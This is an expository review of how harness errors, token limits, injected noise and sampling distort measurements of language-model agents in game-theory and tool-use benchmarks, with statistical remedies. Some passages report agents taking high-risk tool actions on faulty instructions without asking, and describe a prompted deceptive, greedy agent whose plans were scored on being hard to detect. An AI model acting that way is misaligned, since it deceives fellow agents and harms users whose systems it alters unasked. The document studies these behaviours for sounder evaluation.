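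| Treatment of unreadable replies | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Record defection | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| Record cooperation | 90.1% | 91.5% |
| Leave the move out | 90% | 90% |

Y looks 13 percentage points less cooperative than X when the default is defection and slightly more cooperative when the default is cooperation, but neither difference reflects what the models would choose.

Leaving unreadable moves out of the analysis gives the right answer only if the failures are unrelated to the choice being made. If a model runs out of space while deciding whether to punish a betrayal, the analysis would lose the moves that a researcher most wants to see. Leaving these moves out also doesn't undo their effect on the other player, which may already have retaliated against a defection that the first player didn't choose.

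Han and colleagues limited this problem with a check that would flag, but not stop, any collection run in which defaults made up more than 2% of decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite needed no defaults or second attempts in 40,000 decisions. For the other models, the researchers kept only the final moves, so the actual rates can no longer be determined.

A 2% default rate can directly lower cooperation by at most 2 percentage points. Between two tit-for-tat players, it would lower cooperation by about 10 points over ten rounds, because each false defection causes real ones. The study's main finding is that models' cooperation changes when the researchers multiply all the payoffs by the same number. Grok 4.20's cooperation varied by 64 points across payoff sizes, far more than a 2% default rate could explain. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied by only 8 points, which is less than the effect estimated for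 tit-for-tat players.

Han and colleagues argue that if failures had varied with payoff size, they would have shrunk the measured differences rather than created them. This holds only if failures were more common where the model cooperated more. If the model cooperated equally at every payoff size, failures could create a difference, because it would appear to cooperate less wherever its replies failed more often.

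### A token limit that looked like a strategy

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own study after finding this problem on a large scale. Seven models had played 1,855 games with a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. Hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, and Moonshot's reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often reached it before answering, so the software filled in a move.

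| Game | Default move | Share of Kimi K2's moves | How the default makes a player look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | Ruthless |
| Bluffing game | Make the lowest possible claim | 99.5% | Scrupulously honest |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid the amount that theory recommends | 89% | Perfectly rational |

The same failure thus gave the appearance of three different characters. The first version of the paper credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing" in the prisoner's dilemma, a claim the researchers have since retracted. Even if the model had cooperated every time it managed to answer, the record would have shown only 22% cooperation. No other model won or drew a prisoner's dilemma match against it, because a player that always defects can't finish behind its opponent.

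Failure rates also varied by game. GPT-5-mini returned empty replies on 86% of its moves in the bluffing game but on only 1% in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model with few failures in one game will be as reliable in another.

The defaults also distorted the results of models that had answered properly. Across all seven models, about 89% to 95% of valid replies in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative throughout the match, but recorded cooperation fell to 76%. Forced defections lowered the other models' ratings in that game by 116 to 144 points. In the bluffing game, easy wins against opponents that weren't really playing raised ratings by 43 to 176 points.

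The analysis software introduced a further error by reporting a bluffing rate of zero when it found no data, so the first version of the paper concluded that rewording the prompt stopped two models from bluffing. The corrected figures show that rewording left Claude Haiku's rate at about 59% and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%.

Counting failures by type would have made the token problem easier to spot. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing agents, separates replies that contain no action from those that contain a forbidden or malformed one. Replies with no action typically occur when a model's thinking runs too long and the software cuts it off, or when the model doesn't follow the required format.

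### When a failure ends the game

Some harnesses end the game after an illegal move instead of substituting a legal one. In the *MINDGAMES* version of Codenames, a word-association game, an illegal clue ended play immediately, which happened in 39% of final-stage games. Such failures make the opponent look better because it wins without outplaying the other side.

The effect was larger in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception. The top-ranked agent in the small-model division made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended 61 games. Among the top agents, games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game. The organisers conclude that these rankings mostly measured which agents survived other agents' errors, so a high rank is poor evidence of skill at deception.

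Discarding games that fail or time out can also bias the sample. If a model takes longest over difficult decisions, discarding timed-out games will remove the ones that contain those decisions and leave easier ones.

### Low error counts and missing memories

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to publish error counts for a simulation of this kind. Five small open models spend energy on every token they generate, earn energy by answering exam questions, and shut down when they run out. Each run lasts up to 30 rounds. The models made 3.27 errors per run when prompted to maximise their own energy and 2.80 when prompted to maximise the group's, or about 0.65 and 0.56 per agent.

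At these rates, an agent active for all 30 rounds would have an error only about once every 50 rounds. But the agents weren't equally active, and the researchers don't break the errors down by model. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed active for only about five rounds on average in the main competitive runs. If it made most of the errors, they could have affected a large part of its play.

The paper also doesn't specify the fallback action. It may have been idling, which the agents could also choose deliberately. In the main competitive runs, the two larger models idled on 10% and 14% of their actions, while the smaller ones almost never did. Together, the larger models idled about twice per run, which is less than the average number of errors, so errors could account for all of that idling. This matters because Hansen and colleagues suggest that more frequent idling in another version,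 with fewer questions available, might reflect caution.

In their simulation, the agents' behaviour also depended on the history that the harness supplied. Agents normally see their own last ten rounds. When the researchers removed all history, the share of attempts that went to hard questions rose from 38% to 57% in the competitive version. A researcher who didn't know that the history was missing might mistake this for a preference for risk, when the agents couldn't see how often they had failed.

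Harnesses often shorten the history to save space, which changes an agent's behaviour even though the harness doesn't alter any moves. Suppose an agent's rule is never to forgive a defection, but the prompt shows only the last ten rounds. If its opponent defects once and then cooperates, the agent will cooperate again after ten rounds, when the defection drops out of view. Truncation makes this agent look more forgiving than its rule. It could make another agent look less loyal by hiding a long record of cooperation before a recent accident.

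Models can also fail to use information that is still in the prompt. *GameWorld* reports that weaker models are more likely to forget the available actions when the context is long. Agents in *MINDGAMES* tried 45 times to protect players whom the game had already eliminated. If the harness replaces an invalid action like this with a default move, the memory failure is recorded as that move.

### Randomness in the choice of words

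Even when the harness reads every reply correctly, the same model can make different choices in the same situation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The draw follows the model's probabilities exactly when a setting called temperature is 1, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly.

Suppose a model has to answer with one token and gives cooperation a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 16 to 1, so the model cooperates 94% of the time. At T = 2 they become 2 to 1, and it cooperates 67% of the time. Raising the temperature pulls the cooperation rate towards one half, as two-way flips do. If the model reasons in writing first, random sampling also affects the reasoning, so this formula no longer gives the overall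 cooperation rate.

Sampling differs from a flipped move because the sampled answer is itself the intended action, with no earlier choice for the software to override. It therefore makes sense to treat this randomness as part of the model's disposition at a given temperature, and to report the temperature with the result. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a temperature of 1 throughout, so that models could vary their moves as the theory of bluffing requires. They warn that they can't separate the effect of temperature from their measure of how sharply a model responds to payoffs, because both control the randomness of choices in the same mathematical way.

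Sampling matters less for averages over many games. When Han and colleagues repeated their Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite games at four payoff sizes, the cooperation rates changed by 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. The outcome of a single game is much less dependable, since one unlikely defection can change the rest of the game.

### Estimating an error rate from the moves

Han and colleagues estimate error rates for the five models by comparing every ten-round record with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. For each round, they work out what each rule would have played given the actual play so far. They count each rule's mismatches with the record and keep the lowest count. The average of these counts, divided by ten, is the implied error rate.

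| Model | Mismatches in ten rounds | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.73 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.07 | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.12 | 21.2% |

A mismatch can be deliberate. The prompt gave the game's length as ten rounds, which gives a player a reason to defect at the end. An agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and then defects has one mismatch with the closest rule. Its implied error rate is 10%, close to Gemini's, although it did what it planned.

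Mismatches also changed with payoff size. From the smallest payoffs to the largest, they rose from 0.27 to 1.14 per game for Qwen3 and fell from 0.92 to 0.37 for Grok. A constant tendency to slip wouldn't produce either change. The models may have slipped more often at some payoff sizes or followed different rules.

There is some evidence for richer rules. All five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, which none of the four simple rules would produce. But Han and colleagues combined games played by agents given a "selfish" instruction with games played by agents given a "cooperative" one. If some agents always defect and others always cooperate, the combined data will seem to show agents repeating their own moves, even though each follows one of the simple rules. And the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5, which has one of the two highest implied error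 rates, depended only slightly more on its own previous move than on its partner's.

The method can also underestimate randomness because it always picks the closest of four rules. If both players tossed a coin for every move, each would average about 3.3 mismatches in ten rounds, an implied error rate of 33%, even though a harness would have to flip 50% of moves to make play that random. GPT-5.4 Nano's implied rate of 21% is therefore nearly two thirds of the rate for completely random play.

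Han and colleagues warn against reading too much into the estimates, and call random flips a coarse description of why a model departs from a rule. The same caution applies to their suggestion that 20% is the fair noise rate for comparing the two noisiest models with standard strategies. Flipping 20% of a simple strategy's moves at random would match how often these models depart from a rule, but the models may do so at particular moments, such as the last round.

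## Faults injected into tool-using agents and agent teams

Language-model agents also do practical work, such as changing a customer's flight or updating a database. Most errors they encounter there come from people and software, for example when a customer gives a confused instruction or a booking system returns the wrong record. Researchers inject such faults into benchmarks to see how much worse agents perform. The scores depend heavily on how severe and frequent the researchers made the faults, so they don't necessarily predict how agents would cope in real use.

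### Confused customers and unreliable tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrupt either the user's messages or the tools' replies in existing tests of agents. They chose types of noise that were both common and damaging in a large set of logs of people using agents. Their examples include a customer asking how many suitcases she can take on a flight.

| Source | Type of noise | Example |
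|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | She doesn't mention her reservation |
| User | Inconsistent | She thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundant | She asks the same thing twice |
| User | Topic drift | She also asks about meals and seats |
| User | Boundary probing | She asks if one bag over the limit would be accepted |
| Tool | Execution failure | The booking system is unavailable |
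| Tool | Incomplete | The record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool | Erroneous | The record allows three bags instead of one |
| Tool | Misleading | A note adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags |
| Tool | Redundant | The record includes timestamps and log numbers |

A separate language model writes the noise by corrupting a message or a tool's reply. The researchers repeatedly revised this model's instructions to lower the score of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as far as they could while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the final instructions for every agent, which makes the comparison between agents fairer. Because of this tuning, the noise is much harsher than a random sample from the logs would be, though the types of noise are realistic.

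The tasks have to stay solvable because we learn nothing about an agent when it fails an impossible one. This is hard to guarantee when a tool returns false information. If the only record of the booking wrongly lists three bags, an agent that answers "three" has acted reasonably. It can be at fault only if it could have discovered the error, such as through a second record or another query.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, and gave each four attempts at every task. They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning. The table averages the results over all models and modes.

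| Test | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| Deliveries and in-store services (VitaBench) | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| Search questions | 36% | 29% | Not tested |

Tool noise did three times as much damage as user noise on τ²-Bench. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a confused customer meant, but has no other source for what is in the booking system. Their explanation makes sense, but the gap was only about one percentage point on VitaBench, so its size depends a lot on the task.

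### What the drops in score can support

Tool noise changed the ranking on τ²-Bench. Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning scored 87% and ranked first without noise, but scored 56% and ranked joint fourth with it. GPT-5.2 dropped less, from 81% to 61%, and took first place. o3 rose from joint eighth to joint second, which is surprising if the researchers tuned the noise against it.

Which agent would score higher in real use depends on how often noise this severe occurs. Suppose it affected every task in the noisy test but affects only a fraction *q* of real tasks. Qwen3-Max would then score 87 − 31*q* and GPT-5.2 would score 81 − 20*q*, so Qwen3-Max would stay ahead until *q* reached about 55%, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher in the noisy test. If 5% of tasks were affected, the average model's score would fall by about one point instead of 22.

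Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios. They suggest that these models treat noise as meaningful and build elaborate explanations around it. In most of their main results, however, the reasoning models were more robust. Under tool noise on τ²-Bench, they lost 31% of their noise-free score, while the others lost 38%. They also lost a smaller share under user noise, and under both kinds of noise on VitaBench. They lost more only on the search questions (22% against 18%). The two groups contain different models, but the result was similar for the eight models that had versions with and without extended reasoning. In six of them, the reasoning version lost a smaller share to tool noise on τ²-Bench.

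The averages also hide large differences between models. When a tool returned incomplete information in the in-store tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 13%, while o3 fell only from 64% to 62%. Overall, execution failures were the most damaging kind of tool noise and contradictory instructions the most damaging kind of user noise, though ambiguity did more harm to every model in the retail tasks.

Most models' performance also dropped more when noise arrived in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is still cautious early on and has few choices left near the end, but in the middle it acts confidently on whatever it has just read. Tit-for-tat players, by contrast, lose the most from an early error, because the retaliation it sets off can continue for more rounds.

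The detailed results need some caution because the tables are inconsistent. In the delivery tasks, o3's noise-free score is 39% in the table for user noise and 54% in the table for tool noise. It scored 55% under topic drift, which is 16 points above the first baseline but only 1 point above the second. On one set of search questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same six scores as two DeepSeek models, including 44% without noise, although its average over both sets is 17%. The broad finding that noise lowers scores doesn't depend on these entries, but claims about a particular model and type of noise might.

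### Failing a task and doing harm

An agent that tells the customer she can bring three bags fails the task, and so does one that reports that the booking system seems unreliable and stops. Both score zero, so a lower success rate under noise doesn't mean that an agent has become more dangerous.

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure risky actions separately. They start with tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models could complete, then rewrite the instructions to introduce one of four faults: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong value, or ambiguous wording. Some tasks involve operating systems and databases, which the agent can inspect directly, while others use online services, where it sees only the replies to its requests.

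When the seven models couldn't ask questions, the faults lowered their scores by an average of 41% to 50% on the operating system and database tasks, depending on the fault, and by 13% to 34% on the service tasks. Part of this loss was unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to delete a customer's invoices from last year but doesn't name the customer, even a perfect agent can't complete the request without asking.

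Bao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks again with a simulated user who knew the original goal and could answer questions. On the operating system and database tasks, this raised scores by 12 to 24 points when the fault was a missing or wrong value. On the service tasks, it lowered scores, by an average of 25 points when the fault was ambiguous wording. Some agents stopped producing correctly formatted tool calls once they started asking questions, and others gave up too early. The formatting errors resemble the unreadable replies that harnesses turn into moves, since the agent may have known what to do but failed to express it in the required form.

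GPT-5.2's gain from asking about missing or wrong values, one of the largest, may not be real. One table in the paper shows its score rising from 22% to 46%, but another gives its score without questions as 46%, which would make the gain roughly zero.

Bao and colleagues measure risk by counting how often, in tasks involving high-risk tools, an agent avoids using such a tool before asking a useful question or refusing. Agents held back in this way in nearly 60% of tasks with unclear goals, but in only about 29% of those with false assumptions or with missing or wrong values.

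This is better evidence about disposition than a success rate, because the agent chose to act when it could have asked. But the measure counts a risky call whether or not the call damages anything, so it doesn't measure harm, and an agent that never does anything would score 100%. The rate at which agents call the same tools after sound instructions would show whether they are ignoring a warning sign or just using the tools as usual. The paper's first version said the benchmark linked research on clarification to agent safety evaluation. The abstract of *DRIFT-BENCH* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, makes the more modest claim that the benchmark helps diagnose failures caused by faulty inputs.

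### One bad member in a team

Faults can also come from another agent. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four copies of a language model share a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. They talk, then each decides how much to take. The researchers compared groups of four ordinary agents with groups in which they told one agent to be greedy, deceptive, threatening or otherwise uncooperative.

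According to the abstract, cooperative groups always survived for 12 rounds, while uncooperative behaviour could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. But only two of the six models had cooperative groups that always survived for 12 rounds.

| Model | Ordinary groups that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds, ordinary group | Average rounds, one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 12 | 6.0 |
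| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 10 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Mistral 7B's groups collapsed after one round with or without an uncooperative agent. Someone who saw only the runs with that agent would have wrongly blamed it for the collapse.

The bad agent in these groups was carefully planned, unlike a random fault. Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for it, discarded any that broke the rules, and scored the rest on how profitable, persuasive and hard to detect they were, and how well they fitted the intended behaviour. It then revised the best plan after every round. On a 100-point scale that combines survival, earnings, equality and overuse, groups scored about 51 when the bad agent followed a plan made without these extra steps and 16 when all of them were used.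 The damage from one uncooperative agent therefore depends on how much work the researchers put into designing it.

The bad agent's greed is also weak evidence about the model's own disposition, because the agent was prompted to be greedy. The other three agents' choices are more informative, but survival time doesn't separate their effect from the bad agent's. Suppose a fishery starts with 100 units, and whatever remains after each round's catch doubles, up to a limit of 100. Four agents taking 10 units each per round can continue forever. If one of them takes 25 instead, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the next round's catch of 55 exceeds what is left. The group collapses in the fourth round even though three of its members never changed their behaviour.

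As with the inverted choices in Liu and colleagues' stag hunt, the researchers would need to separate the bad agent's direct effect from the others' response to it. They could calculate how long the resource would last if the other three kept taking their usual amounts. If the group collapsed sooner, the others must have started taking more, and if it lasted longer, they must have cut back to compensate.

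### Members who choose at random

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tests a different kind of faulty member. It places language models on a network of about 600 players, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and compares the results with an earlier experiment on people. In some runs, 20% of the players choose their move each round by coin toss.

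The random players make the simulation more realistic, because some people in the original experiment may have played without a stable strategy. The researchers tried several proportions, compared the results with the human data, and chose 20% as an illustration. This gives the figure more empirical support than a customary 5% or 10%, but it shows only that 20% fits the group's behaviour fairly well, not that 20% of people actually played at random.

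Players who choose at random pull a group's cooperation rate towards one half, as two-way flips do, so they can raise it or lower it. On a regular grid, the language models cooperated on 29% of moves and the people on 37%. The random players cooperated on half of theirs, so adding them would have raised overall cooperation to about 33% if the models hadn't changed their behaviour. In a group of reliable cooperators, random players would lower it. A member with a greedy plan pushes cooperation in the same direction whatever the group is like.

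The random players can also make a population's behavior look more varied, and so closer to that of people, without changing how the models play. On the grid, the standard deviation in how often players cooperated was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the models. Replacing a fifth of the models with players that choose by coin toss would raise the population's standard deviation to about 11.

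Adding randomness made the mixed population match people better on some measures. On the less regular network, the correlation between simulated and human cooperation over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74. But the models still did not follow human decision rules, as their responses to their neighbours' previous moves clearly differed from people's. On the grid, the typical error in predicting whether a player would cooperate again after cooperating fell from 40 percentage points but was still 26.

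### Whether the fault rates come from real use

None of these studies reports how often its faults occur in practice.

| Study | Source of the fault types | Source of the fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Logs of real use | Not reported |
| Bao and colleagues | Theories of communication | Every altered task has a fault |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Game theory | One agent in four, by design |
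| *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* | Remarks on the human experiment | Chosen by comparison with human results |

Wang and colleagues come closest, since they chose which types of problems to include based on how often they appeared in their logs. Publishing those frequencies would let readers weight the results for each type by how often it occurs. The logs would also need to come from a similar service, because a travel agency's customers and a database administrator's colleagues probably make different mistakes.

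Injecting a fault into every task is a sensible way to study how an agent responds to faults, because it produces many observations from few runs. But the resulting drop in score can mislead readers who take it as a prediction. If one instruction in 100 rested on a false assumption, a 41% loss on those tasks would lower the overall score by only about 0.4%, and most users would never notice.

Harmful actions need a different calculation, because successes elsewhere don't undo them. Suppose an agent with access to high-risk tools handles 10,000 instructions, 100 of which rest on a false assumption. If it goes ahead in 71% of those cases, it takes 71 risky actions. Some will do no damage, but a single deleted database could matter more than all the tasks the agent failed to finish. A low fault rate is therefore a much better reason to discount a fall in the average score than to discount a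 tendency to act without asking.

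## How to separate a model's disposition from the noise design

Suppose a simulation records that a model cooperated on 74% of its moves. The model may have chosen to cooperate 74% of the time in a game without errors, 80% of the time while the harness flipped 10% of its moves, or 90% of the time while the harness flipped 20%. Economists call this an identification problem: several explanations fit the record equally well, and collecting more of the same data won't show which is right.

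A researcher who knows the error rate can estimate how often the model intended to cooperate. If errors flip each intended move with probability ε, a recorded cooperation rate of r implies an intended rate of (r − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so a recorded rate of 74% with a 10% error rate implies an intended rate of 80%. This average doesn't show which defections the model intended, or whether it intended them because of earlier errors.

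### Building errors into the theory

Economists who study people usually don't know the error rate, so they have to estimate errors and preferences together. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the best-known tool for this. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual version, called logit, the probability that a player chooses option j is

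P(j) = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is the expected payoff from option j and the sum covers all of the player's options. The parameter λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows it makes fewer mistakes. In equilibrium, the expected payoffs already take the other players' mistakes into account.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once with the usual payoffs, defecting earns 1 + p points more than cooperating, where p is the probability that each player cooperates. The equilibrium condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + p))), where a higher λ means players choose more carefully. Purely selfish players with λ = 1 cooperate 23% of the time. Players with λ = 2 who value cooperating itself at 0.61 points cooperate at the same rate, so someone who saw only that rate couldn't tell which kind of player produced it.

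Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a good fit in a single game can be worthless as evidence for quantal response equilibrium. Some economists took the model's often very good fit to experimental data as strong evidence for it. But for any finite game in which players choose once, and any choice frequencies that give every option some chance, some distribution of errors makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be either independent across options or identically distributed across options.

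Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example in which a player's errors average zero, yet the player usually chooses the worse option. Option A pays 1 point and option B pays 2. The player always values B correctly, but overvalues A by 2 points in 90% of cases and undervalues it by 18 points in the other 10%. The player therefore chooses A 90% of the time. Haile and colleagues point out that if errors can take any such form, behaviour in one game gives no information about the payoffs behind it.

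### Assumptions that restore a test

The theory becomes testable once researchers restrict the errors, and Goeree and colleagues propose four conditions for doing so. The player has some chance of choosing every option, and small changes in payoffs never make the choice probabilities jump. Raising an option's expected payoff makes the player choose it more often, and players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones.

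These four conditions can rule out most behavior, even though they sound weak. In one of their games, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row gains 9 points if the choices are Up and Left, gains 1 if they are Down and Right, and loses 1 otherwise. Column loses 1 point when Row gains and gains 1 when Row loses. Under the conditions, Row must play Up at least half the time, and Column must play Left between a sixth and half of the time. That leaves one sixth of all possible combinations of choice frequencies.

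Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across several games while assuming that the errors stay the same. Under this assumption, if one option's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, players must choose that option more often. The assumption can be too strong, because errors may grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues note that people rarely make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies but often do when hundreds of dollars are involved.

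The assumption also affects how to interpret Han and colleagues' finding that language models cooperate at different rates when all the payoffs grow. If a model's errors stay the same size, larger payoffs make its choices less random, so its cooperation rate can change even if its preferences stay the same.

Researchers should also test players separately where they can. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used laboratory data from games similar to the one above. It rejected quantal response behaviour in the pooled data but could not reject it for more than half of the individual players. A pooled test of several models, or of one model with several personas, could likewise reject quantal response behaviour because the players differ.

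### What a simulation can record

A harness that injects execution errors has the model's intended action in memory before changing it, whereas experimenters can't observe what a person meant to do before a slip. Saving the intended action lets researchers separate the model's choices from the injected errors without assuming how those errors are distributed.

A model's intended action can result from a mistake, such as misreading the rules, or be a reaction to an earlier error. The log therefore needs to include what the agent saw before each choice, so that researchers can calculate separate rates for situations such as after mutual cooperation and after an apparent betrayal.

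### A procedure

1. Save the intended, executed and observed versions of every action, and report results for intended and executed actions separately. Mark any moves that the harness filled in because it couldn't read a reply.
2. Run a noise-free arm, which Payne's study lacked, with the same prompts, including any warning about accidents. A further arm without the warning shows whether the warning alone changes behaviour.
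3. Repeat the experiment at several error rates, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. When accidents are rare, the harm they do directly grows roughly in proportion to the rate. A sudden jump between two rates suggests that the agents have changed their approach.
4. Reverse the direction of the errors. If accidents raise actions by up to three rungs, run another arm in which they lower actions by up to three rungs equally often. Comparing the opponents' intended actions then shows whether they respond more strongly to apparent aggression than to apparent restraint.
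5. Give every model the same accidents.
6. Replay runs from just before an accident, with the accident removed.

The last two steps are harder than they sound.

### Giving every model the same accidents

Software produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. But two models tested with the same seed can face different accidents once their runs diverge, for reasons Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*.

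Suppose the harness draws a random number only when a player chooses a nuclear action. Model X chooses one on turns 2 and 3, while model Y first chooses one on turn 3. On turn 3, X therefore gets the second number in the sequence and Y gets the first. From then on, the two models face different accidents despite sharing a seed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes the same problem in disease models, where paired runs quickly diverge after the first difference between them.

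Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "run 12, turn 7, State Alpha". The number for that event is then the same whatever happened earlier. This would be especially useful for a design like Payne's, where the accident rate depends on the model's own assessment of danger. If the number for a turn is 0.08, a player has an accident if its accident rate is 15% but not if it is 5%. The researcher can then list which accidents happened because a model rated the danger higher.

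Matching also makes comparisons more precise. With M pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference between two conditions is

(Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) / M,

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two runs in a pair. If both conditions have the same variance and the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.75, 25 matched pairs are as informative as 100 unmatched ones.

Language models won't always reach a correlation that high, because the harness controls the accidents but not the models' own randomness. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that models on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, partly because of rounding and the way the servers group requests. Shah found that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, repeated its answers exactly.

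### Replaying a run without its accident

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) formally defines a replay for teams of language-model agents. Everything before a chosen step stays fixed, one action changes, and the agents continue under the same rules. The aim is to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, so the replay substitutes the ideal action. Finding that action can be difficult, but to undo an injected accident, the researcher only has to restore the action the agent intended.

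Researchers can estimate an accident's effect by running the game forward from the same turn, perhaps 50 times with the accident and 50 times without it, and comparing the outcomes. One replay isn't enough because a model may choose differently the second time by chance.

Researchers should rerun the step both with and without their change, instead of comparing the replays with the original run. Shah warns that rerunning a step also lets every later random choice come out differently. If the original run ended in an unlikely catastrophe, most reruns will end better, even if the researcher changed something irrelevant.

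Accidents can also cause a catastrophe jointly. If a war needed two accidents, removing either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which is how much each step adds to the risk, averaged over all the orders in which the steps could be added. In an artificial test where two of three steps jointly caused the failure, those two received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step received almost nothing.

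Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for a replay. According to Shah, the best methods that ask a language model to find the step that caused a failure are right about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

Even a good replay combines different effects. An accidental strike can provoke the opponent, but it can also limit the opponent's options by destroying its forces. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates an action's effect through other agents' responses from its effect through the environment. In one test, a planner told another agent which object to pick up. Changing the instruction had the same total effect as changing the other agent's action, but the instruction's effect came entirely through that agent's response. In a crisis game, a researcher could keep the damage from an accidental strike the same but tell the opponent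 that the strike was unintended. Any change in the opponent's choices would then come from its view of the attacker's intentions.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two players face a ten-turn crisis, and a run ends in catastrophe if either player takes the highest action on a ladder. In the noisy arm, each action has a 5% chance of accidentally moving up one or more rungs. An accident changes only the action itself, so it can affect later turns only through the players' reactions.

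| Condition | Catastrophes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Noise-free arm | 40 |
| Noise-free arm, with accidents added to the logs afterwards | 90 |
| Noisy arm | 190 |

The middle row requires no more model calls. The researcher goes through the logs of the noise-free arm, draws random accidents for the actions at the usual rate, and counts a catastrophe if an accident would have raised an action to the top of the ladder. The players never saw these accidents, so they couldn't react to them.

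Accidents therefore directly caused 50 of the 150 extra catastrophes in the rise from 40 to 190. The other 100, two thirds of the rise, came from the models' reactions.

Counting accidental final moves would give a different answer. Suppose the noisy arm's log records 70 catastrophes in which an accident raised the last action and 120 in which players chose that action themselves. This method would put the direct effect at 70, but about 20 of those accidents caused a catastrophe only because earlier accidents had already led players to choose more dangerous actions.

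Most of the 190 catastrophes also depend on the 5% accident rate the researcher chose. A more useful figure is the number of extra catastrophes per run disturbed by accidents. If 600 runs had an accident that players could still react to, reactions caused about one extra catastrophe for every six of these runs. In a deployed system where such an accident affected one crisis in 100, reactions would add about 0.17 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, compared with 10 in the simulation. This assumes that the deployed models face similar situations and react to one accident about as strongly as they did to all the accidents in a simulated run, which sometimes had several.

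### How many runs are enough

With 1,000 runs in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise is about 12 to 18 points. With 14 runs in each arm, the researcher would expect about one catastrophe without noise and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each model had fourteen entries in Payne's tournament, and Claude never reached strategic war in any of them. If the true chance were p per entry, the probability of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)¹⁴. This falls to 5% when p is about 19%, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. It is good evidence that Claude didn't choose strategic war in most games of this kind, but weak evidence that it never would. The calculation treats the entries as independent, although two of them came from the same game.

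The usual formula for error bars, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), hides this uncertainty. It uses the observed rate for p, so zero events give an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred observations. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. For no events in 14 entries, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 22%. For one event, which was Gemini's result, it runs from 1% to 31%, so the two intervals largely overlap.

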